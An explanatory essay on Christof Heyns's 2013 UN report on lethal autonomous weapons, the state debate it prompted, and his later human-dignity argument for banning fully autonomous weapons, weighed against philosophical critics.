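# Christof Heyns's 2013 UN report and the human dignity case against autonomous weapons

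## What did Heyns's 2013 report say, and what did it ask states to do?

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, a professor of human rights law at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, presented a report on these weapons to the United Nations Human Rights Council and asked states to suspend work on them until they had agreed on rules. He was the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert appointed by the Council whose recommendations do not bind states. His subject was unlawful killing, which in practice meant police shootings, death sentences and, increasingly, drone strikes. Between 2013 and 2017 he argued that a machine should not decide to kill even when it would choose a lawful target and hit it.

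### Where the report came from

Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs. The 22-page report (UN document A/HRC/23/47) is dated 9 April 2013, and Heyns presented it in Geneva on 30 May. Wareham (2013), in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, called it the first in-depth review of the issue under UN auspices. Mary Wareham was not neutral, because she coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups that had launched in London that April and whose members had advised Heyns while he was preparing the report.

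Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had already raised the subject in an August 2010 report to the UN General Assembly. He complained that human rights bodies had barely looked at robotic weapons, partly because they seemed like science fiction. Alston wanted the Secretary-General to convene soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to discuss safety standards, testing and recording devices. The last item on his list was whether lethal force should ever be fully automated, a question he called fundamental.

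Two publications in 2012 took that question further. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, concluded that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet legal standards. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that the laws of war implicitly require a human being to make the decision to kill. Heyns drew on both publications and on their opponents.

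### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch already used the report's definition. Heyns also used military terms that describe a person's place in the "loop" of decision and action. With a human *in* the loop, a person makes each decision to use lethal force, as the operator of an armed drone does. With a human *on* the loop, the machine decides while a person watches and can override it. With humans *out* of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets on its own. Heyns doubted that the power to override would always be meaningful, because a robot may decide in nanoseconds, from data that its supervisor cannot practically inspect. He counted such a weapon as autonomous.

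Even then, people stay in what he called the "wider loop" because they program the machine's goals and decide when to switch it on. Autonomy here means the ability to function in open, unpredictable surroundings, not free will. An automatic device, such as a household appliance, needs structured surroundings.

Heyns's list of existing systems included the American Phalanx, a ship's gun system that automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft, and Israel's Harpy, which finds and destroys radar emitters. Samsung Techwin had built guard robots for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, which humans operated but which had an "automatic mode". Heyns wrote that no one had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. That doesn't quite fit his own definition, which covers machines that attack radars as well as machines that attack people. The American delegate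 told the Council that the Aegis and Patriot missile defences, in use for decades, already met the definition.

### The practical case

Heyns first argued that autonomous weapons could make it easier for states to go to war. People are averse to getting killed, to losing those they love and to killing others, and these aversions restrain governments less when they can send machines. The public may lose interest, and the decision to use force may become largely financial or diplomatic. Heyns also disputed supporters' claim that unmanned weapons are a cheaper substitute for troops on the ground. If the public would not support an invasion, he wrote, the alternative may be no force at all. Total deaths could therefore rise even if each war killed fewer people.

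Heyns addressed the objection that, by this reasoning, states should also refuse smart bombs or anything else that makes war less bloody. He answered that lowering the risk to soldiers differs in kind from removing it, because a conflict in which one side risks only money is closer to one-sided killing than to war. The distinction is fair, but the argument counts nearly as much against remote-controlled weapons, since a drone crew at a desk in another country is already out of danger.

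International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and forbids them to target civilians. Its rule of proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Heyns thought autonomous weapons would have difficulty complying with both rules. Their sensors were inadequate, and a robot would struggle to recognise that a soldier was wounded and out of the fight, or was surrendering. In an insurgency, it might have to identify fighters by their behaviour alone. Proportionality is harder still, because the value of a target changes from moment to moment and lawyers explain the rule through notions such as "common sense" and the "reasonable military commander". Heyns wrote that whether programmers could turn these notions into code "remains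 to be seen".

Heyns left open the possibility that autonomous weapons could comply with international humanitarian law. A weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but one that has to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not.

Then there is the question of whom to blame. Heyns warned of an accountability gap, a situation in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing by a machine. The robot has no moral agency, so the search moves to the people around it:

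- Commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known of the plan and failed to prevent it, or if they did not punish the culprit afterwards. A commander may not understand a robot's programming well enough for that test to be fair.
- Programmers and manufacturers might owe damages, as they do for faulty products. But a great many people build such a machine, perhaps none of them understands how all its parts interact, and the victims would have to sue in a foreign country, often without the means to do it.

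Heyns concluded that if no one can be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, using it is unethical and unlawful. But he thought states might be able to close this gap. They could assign responsibility in advance, divide it among several people, or change the rules on command responsibility. They could also fit the weapons with recorders and review the footage after every lethal use. By his account, robots that leave a digital trail could even be easier to scrutinise than soldiers.

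The law on killing is stricter outside armed conflict. Docherty explains in *The Human Rights Implications of Killer Robots* that, under human rights law, a killing must be necessary, a last resort and proportionate to the threat. Heyns thought robots were bound to have difficulty with these standards, which raised the risk of arbitrary deprivation of life, meaning killing that breaches international law and so violates the right to life. Drones had already been used outside recognised battlefields, and he expected states to use autonomous weapons there too, for targeted killings abroad and to suppress protest at home. Robots might appeal to a government because they do not question their commanders or stage coups.

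His last practical worry was how others would respond to these weapons. "Riskless war" removes the risk for only one side, and an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at may attack civilians instead. The first states to use the weapons might not keep their lead, because other states would buy or build their own versions, some less carefully programmed to obey the law. Criminals or armed groups might also hack or capture them. Nobody could be sure how the algorithms of opposing forces would interact.

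### What Heyns conceded

Campaigners welcomed the report warmly, but it also contains many points in favour of autonomous weapons. Heyns wrote that robots would not typically act out of revenge, panic, anger or fear. They do not rape, and they would not torture unless someone programmed them to. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may fire at once, but a robot has no life to protect, so it can move closer and "shoot second". Heyns cited the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law. Supporters of the weapons argued that robots should be compared with how soldiers actually behave, "which is not always a very high standard". Heyns reported that argument without adopting it, and later in the report he warned against judging machines by the minimum that the law expects of humans.

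In his strongest concession, Heyns noted that states might have a duty to use autonomous weapons if the machines could comply with the law better than humans. Some human rights groups had similarly argued that an army with smart bombs should not drop less discriminating ones.

Heyns found it unclear how autonomous weapons could satisfy the law in many respects, but foreseeable that they could do so in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. He put the burden of proof on those who wish to deploy them, who must show that specific uses should be allowed in particular circumstances, and he wrote that "considerable proof will be required". He also raised a separate objection that it may be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, however well it performs.

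### A moratorium, and what it left out

In paragraph 113 Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to call on every state to declare its own moratorium on LARs. Each state would stop, at the least, testing, producing and assembling them, buying them or passing them on, and deploying or using them. Unlike a ban, the moratoria would be temporary, staying in force until states had agreed on an international framework. In paragraph 114 he asked for the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a High Level Panel of experts in fields from robotics and military operations to ethics. Within a year the panel was to publish a report taking stock of the technology, assessing existing law and proposing a framework. Heyns also urged states to be more open about how they review the legality of new weapons.

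The seven activities do not include development, though many summaries say they do. The UN's own press release, reprinted in Wittes (2013), *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots*, opens with a call for a "global pause in the development and deployment" of the weapons, but its later list of activities omits both development and testing. Article 36, a British campaign group, also described a moratorium on development in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013).

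Heyns probably left out research and development deliberately. Elsewhere in the report he names it among the activities that weapons treaties typically restrict, so he had it in mind. He also observes that respect for free scientific study discourages regulation of research, and that the same robotic platform can defuse a bomb or carry a gun. By writing "at least", he invited states to go further, but a government could have complied fully with paragraph 113 while its engineers continued to design autonomous weapons up to the first test.

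Unlike Human Rights Watch, Heyns did not ask for a ban, partly because he thought the factual question was open. If these machines might sometimes save lives, rejecting them outright could mean failing to protect life. He believed both camps accepted the need for caution and some control beyond existing law. Experts had also argued that rules should address how people use the technology, since an autonomous weapon is made of components that have many other uses.

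Heyns's case for a pause also rested on timing. He drew on a dilemma from David Collingridge's 1980 work on the social control of technology. Little may be known about a technology's risks before it exists, but vested interests may block control once it does. Aeroplanes and drones were both first used in war only for surveillance, and states armed them when doing so offered an advantage. A pause would prevent steps that are hard to reverse while leaving the final decision open.

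The US Department of Defense had set a partial precedent in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09, which barred the development and fielding of autonomous weapons unless officials followed set procedures. Heyns praised it as "a form of moratorium" that might help win support for others. Human Rights Watch (2013) called it the world's first such moratorium, but pointed out that it ran for up to ten years and that senior officials could waive it.

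### The debate of 30 May 2013

This was the first time states had discussed autonomous weapons in an international forum. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013) lists twenty states that spoke. They included all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), four other European states (Austria, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland), four African states (Algeria, Egypt, Morocco and Sierra Leone), four Latin American states (Argentina, Brazil, Cuba and Mexico) and three other Asian states (Indonesia, Iran and Pakistan). Argentina spoke for the Latin American and Caribbean group, and Pakistan made a second statement for the Organization of the Islamic Conference. The European Union also made a statement.

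No state opposed further discussion, but far fewer supported an actual pause. In the verbatim statements Wareham collected, only Sierra Leone and Cuba plainly endorse the moratorium, and Cuba's delegate added the endorsement while speaking, as it was not in the written text. Pakistan wanted to go beyond national moratoria to a ban, and cited the treaty that had prohibited blinding laser weapons. Brazil, Switzerland and Sierra Leone backed the High Level Panel. China thought the issue needed more study.

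The United Kingdom resisted most openly. It considered existing law sufficient and had no plans to support an international ban. Article 36 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots both reported that Britain had also rejected the moratorium. This was a reasonable inference, but the British delegate never mentioned the moratorium.

Most of the other resistance concerned the venue. The European Union, Austria, France and the United States said that the Human Rights Council was the wrong place for the discussion. The United States wanted a forum that focused on humanitarian law and included the states building such systems. France said that it neither had nor intended to acquire weapons able to fire independently. It questioned the need for the panel and proposed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. According to the summary by UN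 Geneva (2013), Heyns replied that the issue belonged to both the disarmament and the human rights communities.

The High Level Panel appears never to have met. Wareham reported that Sweden would take up Heyns's recommendations in a 2014 Council resolution, but the Swedish delegate had promised only paragraphs on "the substance of the issue", which referred to extrajudicial executions in general. The Council held an expert panel in September 2014, but it was about armed drones. According to UN Geneva (2014), some speakers objected even to that, saying that the Council should not discuss weapons as a theme.

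By then the main talks had moved to the CCW. In June 2014 Docherty still urged states to adopt the moratoria proposed in 2013, while Heyns asked the Council to "remain engaged". He made a similar request in a 2016 report, excerpted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a survey of the Special Rapporteurs' work. He warned that other UN bodies did not have the same role in domestic law enforcement, so if the Council ignored these weapons, there would be "a clear protection gap" for people facing police armed with them.

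## How does Heyns argue that a machine should not kill even a lawful target?

Heyns set out his objection in principle in paragraphs 89 to 97 of the 2013 report. He asked whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill", even if they could obey international humanitarian law and were proven to save lives on average. He called this an "overriding consideration", because if it is wrong, no amount of technical competence can justify the weapons. The objection extends to enemy fighters, whom an army may lawfully kill, while the practical worries about distinction and proportionality mainly concern civilians.

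Heyns thought that most legal and moral codes assume that humans make the decision to end a life. He saw this assumption in the Hague Convention of 1907, which requires combatants to have a person in command, and in the Martens Clause, an old provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principle of humanity". He wrote that somebody has to decide to start the killing and take moral responsibility for each death. Without that person, he argued, no one is morally responsible for the deaths, and there is a gap in legal accountability as well. He concluded that because "machines lack morality and mortality", they should not have life-and-death powers over humans.

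Heyns also argued from history. The leaders who founded the United Nations had made the central military decisions of the world wars, and nearly seventy years had since passed without another global war. Heyns read this as a long-term effect of holding humans responsible for killing. The evidence is thin, because nuclear weapons and many other changes in those years could also explain the absence of a global war. But the argument explains why he worried about what happens to societies that stop making decisions about killing, as well as about the person targeted.

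The word "dignity" does not appear in the 2013 report, where Heyns wrote of the "value of life". He came closest to the idea when he described autonomous weapons as "mechanized pesticide". He made dignity central a year later, in a May 2014 talk to CCW delegates, reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. There he called dignity a legal right that mainly protects the people a weapon targets, and suggested that campaigners' emphasis on civilian casualties could look "one-sided". Heyns (2016) developed the idea in *Autonomous weapons systems*, a book chapter subtitled "living a dignified life and dying a dignified death". He started from the premise that using force on another person has always been intensely personal. He argued that drones made the attacker physically absent, and that autonomous weapons would make the attacker psychologically absent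 too.

### The argument in steps

Heyns made the argument most fully in April 2017, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, an article for the *South African Journal on Human Rights*. He separated two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether machines follow the rules on targeting at least as well as humans do. To answer it, he imagined a kind of Turing test in which experts compare the results of human and machine targeting, and the machine passes if it consistently matches or beats the humans. The second question, "Should they do it?", remains open even if the machine passes.

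His objection is to "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning those over which no human has meaningful control. That is a narrower class than autonomous weapons in general. Heyns did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People whom the law of war allows an enemy to kill still have a right not to die arbitrarily, and a right to dignity.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether force is necessary in the case at hand.
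3. Those who program or switch on a fully autonomous weapon decide in advance and in the abstract. Nobody considers the case itself.
4. Killings by such a weapon are therefore arbitrary and violate the right to life, however accurate they are.
5. Respecting a person's dignity means treating that person as an irreplaceable individual and never as a mere object.
6. A fully autonomous weapon treats its target as an object and leaves the target nobody to appeal to.
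7. It also prevents the people in whose name it kills from acting as moral agents, so it violates dignity on both sides.
8. The right to life protects a dignified life, which is more than biological survival. A weapon's power to save lives therefore doesn't settle the matter in its favour.
9. States should ban fully autonomous weapons, including any that would save lives.

The right-to-life strand (premises 1 to 4) and the dignity strand (5 to 7) can each stand if the other falls.

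### Killing without deliberation

Heyns argues that nobody can delegate a power they do not have, and that humans have no authority to use force without applying their minds, so they cannot pass such an authority to a machine. He took the premise about human authority from the unstated requirement of a human decision that Asaro had found in the laws of war.

In war, international humanitarian law determines whether a killing is arbitrary. If an attack satisfies the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, the only rule it could still breach is Asaro's implied requirement. The Hague Convention's words about command don't prove that this requirement exists, since an autonomous weapon can have a human commander. Heyns mostly appealed to practice, arguing that where lives are at stake, we expect an identifiable person to think about the case and take responsibility.

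Heyns also responded to the objection that computers are the best protection against arbitrariness because they treat like cases alike. He argued that war seldom presents exactly the same case twice, and that machines that learn may end up behaving differently from one another. He added in a footnote that consistency is not a virtue in itself, since genocide is also consistent.

Heyns put a lot of weight on when the decision to kill is made. Under human rights law, police must leave that decision until the last possible moment. The law of war is looser, but war is supposed to be a temporary exception that rests on an emergency. When a soldier decides on the spot that a death is necessary, often at personal risk, the decision is some evidence that the emergency is real, which a programmer working from hypothetical scenarios cannot provide. Heyns conceded that every unmanned system, including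 drones, weakens this element.

Heyns also made a more important concession, that deliberation has to occur "somewhere in the decision-making loop" that leads to an attack, not before every shot. Otherwise he would have had to condemn much ordinary artillery fire. But this concession makes it hard to distinguish artillery fire from the use of autonomous weapons, because an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against a known enemy position has also deliberated about the attack.

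### The hope of mercy

Heyns began his dignity argument with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's phrase "equal concern and respect", which he took to mean that we must treat people as separate and irreplaceable. Slavery and rape violate dignity because they turn a person into an instrument. Heyns argued that an autonomous weapon turns its target into an object for destruction, a string of zeros and ones. The target cannot appeal, "futile or not", to the enemy's humanity, because no human enemy is present.

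Heyns accepted that most people who die in modern war never get the chance to plead with anyone, but he argued that the possibility has never quite disappeared. His example was Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a damaged American B-17 bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns wrote that force in war today has to pass two thresholds: the attack must be legal, and a human being must also judge it warranted. A fully autonomous weapon removes the second threshold, at which a human sometimes concludes "It's lawful, but it's awful" and holds back.

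Part of Heyns's argument predicts that autonomous weapons will kill people whom a human would have spared. Whether they do depends on how states program them. Heyns assumed that designers would set the weapons to use all the force the law allows, and thought the arms market might encourage this, but a state could in principle order more restraint. Human discretion can also lead to more killing, as Heyns accepted when he wrote about soldiers acting from fear and revenge.

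Heyns also claims that losing the hope of mercy is itself an injury, even if nobody would have shown mercy. In 2014 he compared this loss to life imprisonment without parole, which many legal systems regard as inhuman. In his April 2015 talk to the CCW, he extended the hope to include the enemy making a mistake, but it is hard to see why someone's dignity should depend on that chance.

Heyns thought that being killed by a machine matters to the living, who know they may die that way. He drew on the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande's idea that a human life is a story and that endings matter in stories. He also compared killing by machine to methods of execution, such as beheading, that international law forbids even where it permits the death penalty. But he admitted in a footnote that this comparison is imperfect, since a rocket kills in the same way whether a human or a machine launches it.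 The wrong must then lie entirely in how the decision to kill was made.

Heyns thought the side that deploys the weapons also loses dignity, because being a moral agent means making choices and answering for them. He told the CCW in 2015 that this explained why so many military officers were reluctant to adopt autonomous weapons. He also worried that rich countries would probably use them against poorer ones, and he urged African states to join the debate for that reason.

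### Dignified life and ubuntu

Unlike the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights lists dignity as a separate right, guaranteeing respect for "the dignity inherent in a human being". The commission that oversees the Charter linked dignity to the right to life in its General Comment No. 3, from which Heyns took the phrase "dignified life".

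The comment, in the African Commission's *Soft Law Instruments of the ACHPR*, bases its broad reading of the right to life on communal values, under which the worth of one person's life depends on the worth of other people's. AfricLaw's *The right to life in Africa* (2016) traces this to ubuntu, a southern African philosophy often summed up as "I am because we are". Heyns pointed readers to *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* (2016) for the same link. Its author, Thompson Chengeta, was also his research assistant on the 2017 article.

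Ubuntu could help Heyns explain why a machine killing one soldier might diminish everybody, but he never spelled that out, and the word occurs only in a footnote of an article subtitled "an African perspective". A communal ethic might equally favour whichever weapon leaves more people alive. Heyns also used the idea of a dignified life more broadly than usual. As AfricLaw explains, the General Comment uses it to bring in economic and social rights, so that widespread poverty becomes unacceptable. Heyns extended it to who, or what, may decide that a combatant dies.

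### Do the comparisons hold?

Heyns supported his case with four comparisons, the best of which is to the mandatory death penalty. A legislature that orders death for everyone who meets certain criteria decides in advance and leaves the judge no room to consider the individual, and the UN Human Rights Committee has found that this violates the right to life. Using an algorithm to fire on anyone who fits a profile is similar. But a convict is in custody and a court has time to consider the case, while the law of war lets commanders target whole categories of people by their status or conduct. A human soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier without considering that person individually. The comparison therefore shows why we might value individual judgement, but not whether the law of war requires it.

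Heyns imagined a computer judge whose rulings lawyers could not tell from a human judge's. He suggested that we would still refuse to regard its decisions as justice. Many readers will agree, but this rests on an intuition and on his impression in 2017 that computer judges had few serious supporters. He acknowledged that a court differs from a battlefield, where people have to respond to emergencies.

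Heyns first used the ticking bomb in the article, an imaginary case in which torturing a prisoner would reveal where a bomb is, to warn against settling grave questions through invented cases before any real emergency has arisen. That warning is awkward for him, because a ban on autonomous weapons is also a decision in advance about cases that have yet to arise. Later he used the ban on torture to show that human rights law forgoes some ways of saving lives. That is true, but the law forbids all torture, whereas it already allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants.

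The fourth comparison is a judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the defence minister to authorise the air force to shoot down an airliner that someone meant to use as a weapon. The court struck this power down in 2006. One ground was that the federal government had no competence to pass such a rule (Federal Constitutional Court, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void*, 2006). The other was that the rule violated the right to life in conjunction with human dignity. Lepsius, writing in the *German Law Journal*, took the central question to be whether the state may weigh the lives of people in the plane against those of people on the ground, and the court held that it may not.

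So Heyns could fairly cite the case to show that dignity sometimes prevails over saving lives, but it helps him much less with lawful targets. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* limits its finding on dignity to the "innocent people on board" and does not extend it to the attackers. This limit does not transfer neatly to war, because a soldier is not a hijacker and a conscript may have had very little choice. Still, Heyns needed the case to cover combatants, and a combatant in the middle of an attack looks more like the hijacker than the passenger.

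Heyns also thought the Act was wrong partly because parliament had decided a hypothetical case in advance. Yet the Act left the final decision to a human minister, who would make it when a real aircraft was in the air. The court still found a violation, so its objection cannot have been to a lack of human deliberation.

### What meaningful human control permits

Meaningful human control means that a person exercises enough judgement over the use of force to be its real author and answerable for it. Heyns credited the term to the organisation Article 36. Its director, Nash (2014), insisted in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* that human commanders must judge the legality of each attack. Heyns's test was whether the weapon remains a tool, which does not require people to have full control, or even more control than the machine has. He could imagine a weapon meeting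 this test even if humans only wrote its original program and could override its decisions, provided events moved slowly enough for them to do so.

He worked through an example. An important enemy commander is inside a building that also contains civilians, along with computers that hold the enemy's plans. Depending on the commander's importance and the number of civilians, the law may allow an air force to flatten the building. Suppose instead that a weapon can enter, find the commander and attack nobody else. The civilians survive, and so does the information. Heyns thought this could count as meaningful human control, for three reasons:

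- A human being has identified the specific target.
- The weapon operates in a confined space.
- It strikes soon after its users send it in.

This weapon is still autonomous, because once inside it finds and attacks the commander on its own. The commander cannot plead with it or hope for mercy. If the loss of mercy were what made machine killing an affront to dignity, this killing would be as much of an affront as one by a fully autonomous weapon. Yet Heyns held that the problem of reducing people to objects "does not arise" where human control is meaningful. His conclusion therefore depends on a person having chosen this target, and the passages on hope and mercy support it less than their prominence suggests.

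Even in this case, Heyns accepted the weapon only provisionally, because states might have to give it up altogether if armies were likely to misuse it where human control was weaker. He compared it to the anti-personnel landmine, which someone could conceivably use lawfully in a particular case but is too open to abuse to allow.

### The machine that would save lives

In May 2014 Heyns considered the hardest case, a fully autonomous weapon that targets better than humans and so saves lives. He asked whether it was better for fewer people to die without dignity or for more to die with it, and said he could see no "quick and easy answer". He hoped meaningful human control would offer a compromise.

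In April 2015 Heyns told the CCW that, as the UN's expert on the right to life, he was first inclined to think that life should always prevail. But if the weapons were fully autonomous, he said, saving lives was "a benefit we have to do without", because letting uncontrolled machines kill some people to save others used those killed as a means to an end. He had called for a moratorium in 2013, and now he called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

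The objection about means is not enough by itself, because soldiers regularly kill enemy fighters to protect civilians, and Heyns did not think that was always wrong. The objection also requires the claim that human control makes the killing a different kind of act.

In 2017 Heyns accepted that "very large numbers of lives" might be at stake. But he argued that neither humans nor machines will be infallible, so states must compare all the advantages and disadvantages of each, including the effect on what we regard as a dignified life. In his view, we do not always choose the safest course, which is why human rights law limits mass surveillance even where it would expose terrorist plots. He also denied that the choice was simply between civilians' lives and combatants' dignity. Autonomous weapons would still make mistakes, and if nobody were accountable for those mistakes, that would itself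 violate the right to life.

The point about mistakes weakens as the machines improve, since better targeting leaves fewer wrongful deaths to answer for. The case then depends more on the claim that the right to life means a right to a *dignified* life, which Heyns used to argue that the rights to life and dignity do not compete. But under the ban he wanted, civilians whom a more accurate weapon would have saved would die, and they had a right to a dignified life too. He never said how many such deaths would be too many. Although he said in 2015 that conflicts between life and dignity call for case-by-case judgement, his ban would apply to every case.

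Finally, Heyns argued that if machines do the killing for generations, people will have less reason to prevent wars, and that nothing in machine learning suggests the machines will look for peaceful alternatives. An army could comply with the law in every strike while its society lost control over war as a whole. He had little evidence for this prediction, but the argument would apply even to a weapon that never hit a civilian.

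## Does the dignity argument survive its critics?

Some critics of Heyns's argument still want a ban on autonomous weapons. They think dignity is a poor reason for one, because the word is too vague or because many other weapons violate dignity too. Other critics argue that a sufficiently accurate machine would protect dignity better than soldiers do.

### Is the idea too vague?

The main complaint about the word "dignity" comes from the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), a chapter in the same book as Heyns's essay on dying a dignified death, he called dignity "an essentially open concept" that lets fierce opponents express agreement. That openness helps states draft a declaration, but it doesn't help them decide whether a particular weapon violates dignity.

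Birnbacher objected to three "inflationary" uses of the word "dignity": applying it to the human species instead of to individuals, stretching it to cover everything immoral, and using it to express disgust and end the discussion. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey explains that he instead tied dignity to a short list of individual rights, including the right not to suffer severe humiliation, to have a minimum of freedom and quality of life, and not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends.

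Birnbacher then asked whose rights autonomous weapons would violate. He excluded soldiers because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Civilians might live in such dread of an unpredictable weapon that their dignity would suffer, but as Sharkey notes, drones and remote-controlled missiles can cause the same dread.

Heyns can answer part of this criticism. His claim that a machine treats its target as an object is about an individual, so it isn't inflated in Birnbacher's sense, though his claim that these weapons would make the world "a bleaker place" may be. Birnbacher was also too quick to exclude soldiers. The Polish philosopher Maciej Zając, in *No Right To Mercy* (2020), also rejects the dignity argument, but he points out that the law forbids killing soldiers by treachery or in ways that cause needless suffering. Soldiers can therefore be wronged by how they are killed,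 even when they are lawful targets.

The political scientists Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), reply that the law of war is full of vague ideas, such as proportionality, unnecessary suffering and even the notion of a civilian. This only partly answers the objection, because lawyers who argue over particular cases of proportionality still agree that it weighs civilian harm against military advantage. Writers on dignity disagree about whether it is a right or the basis of other rights, and about whether groups can have it. Chengeta tried to give dignity more content in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* by defining humanity through ubuntu, but that definition would need support from states with other traditions.

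The word "dignity" can't establish the case against autonomous weapons by itself. Lim (2019) argues in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that simply asserting that the weapons threaten dignity assumes what needs proving. But Heyns also named specific wrongs, such as the absence of human judgement, and critics can assess those whatever they think of the word.

### Shells, mines and bombs

Older weapons also kill people who have no chance to plead. In *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?* (2016), Adam Saxton, then a research intern at a Washington think tank, asked whether infantrymen killed by machine-gun fire in the trenches of the First World War died with more dignity than soldiers whom an autonomous machine gun might kill. He thought that war itself damages dignity and that using a weapon doesn't violate dignity just because the weapon is autonomous.

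Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, developed the objection in a personal post for the ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross) in 2018. She considered two accounts of dignity. On the first, from Immanuel Kant, people have unconditional worth because they can govern themselves. Killing them against their will destroys that ability, whether the weapon is a rifle or a robot. On the second, from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, everyone now has the high rank that once belonged to nobles, so it might be an insult for a lower kind of thing to kill a person. Pop objects that death from a virus would then be an insult too.

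One reply to the virus example is that normally nobody sends a virus, and any insult comes from the people who choose to use a machine. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, the philosopher Leonard Kahn (2022) gives the example of a university that has to clear diseased vermin from a derelict building. Few people would mind if it sent an autonomous robot to kill the vermin, but many would object to sending one to kill human beings, even if it were just as accurate as a person. On this view, using the robot against people expresses contempt for them.

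Zając rejects the comparison with vermin. Nobody offers vermin the chance to surrender or treats their wounds, whereas an autonomous weapon that obeyed the law would have to stop attacking soldiers who surrendered or were out of the fight. He adds that soldiers fire at an enemy because the enemy is a threat, and that a law-abiding machine would do so for the same reason. This answers the charge of contempt fairly well, but not Heyns's other charge, that nobody has judged whether this killing is necessary.

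The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) takes up that charge in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*. If someone programs a weapon to attack enemy soldiers and it picks one of three, the programmer has decided that soldiers will die, and the machine has only made what Leveringhaus calls a "micro-choice" among them. A mortar crew firing at enemy positions doesn't choose which soldier dies either, and NATO pilots bombing from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war probably weren't thinking mainly about the value of each life. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none do.

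An anti-personnel mine is an even closer parallel, because it kills whoever steps on it with no operator present. Many states agreed to ban these mines in 1997. Rosert and Sauer recount that campaigners won the ban by presenting mines as weapons that strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. They didn't need to argue that a mine violates the dignity of the soldier it kills.

Leveringhaus himself gives the best reply. Soldiers have often refused to fire on an enemy, even under orders, and a bomber's crew still has to decide whether to press the button. Once someone has launched a weapon that needs no further human input, nobody can revise the decision to kill. A shell in flight can't be called back either, but it lands within seconds or minutes, while an autonomous weapon might search for hours as the situation changes below it. This difference is real, but one of degree, and a mine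 left in the ground for years is worse in this respect than most autonomous weapons would be.

Leveringhaus doesn't regard this as an argument from dignity. He thinks the loss of human agency makes using the weapons hard to justify, though saving enough lives could justify it. Heyns needed an absolute objection, and the comparison with older weapons makes one hard to defend. He could accept that some older weapons also violate dignity, but he would then have to explain why states should ban only the new ones.

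### Do soldiers have a right to mercy?

Zając tries to show that most dignity arguments really rest on other concerns. He argues that a machine's choices can't be arbitrary if it reliably attacks only the people whom the law allows it to attack, so the worry about arbitrary killing is really a worry that machines will break the law. This doesn't answer Heyns, who meant that no human had considered the killing. That would still be true if the machine attacked only lawful targets.

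Zając does accept one argument as truly about dignity, the argument from mercy, by which he means sparing an enemy whom one may lawfully kill. Soldiers who fight on have no right to protection, unlike those who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. Saxton likewise treats compassion in battle as praiseworthy but not always required by law or morality.

Zając also doubts that mercy does much good. His example is Ulysses S. Grant, the Union general in the American Civil War, who saw a mass of Confederate troops fleeing as their side evacuated Richmond and decided not to turn his artillery on them, hoping to capture them soon. This put his own soldiers at risk, because they had to fight those same troops for the next week, and Grant worried that the Confederates would get away and become guerrillas. An ordinary private knows much less than a general about the wider battle, so Zając expects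 mercy by privates to do more harm than good on average, at least on the just side of a war.

But this argument is weaker when machines replace soldiers, because an army that spares an enemy then risks equipment rather than a comrade's life. Zając recognizes this in the case he finds most troubling, children and slaves forced to fight. He cites a small American unit in Afghanistan that refused to consider shooting a six-year-old acting as a lookout for the Taliban. He thinks stricter rules of engagement, non-lethal weapons and accompanying human soldiers could largely solve the problem. They might, but someone still has to foresee such situations and write rules for them.

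Zając also predicts that armies will stop sending conscripts against autonomous weapons because it would be futile, just as they gave up cavalry charges after the invention of the machine gun. The comparison is not reassuring, because generals in the First World War sent infantry against machine guns for years.

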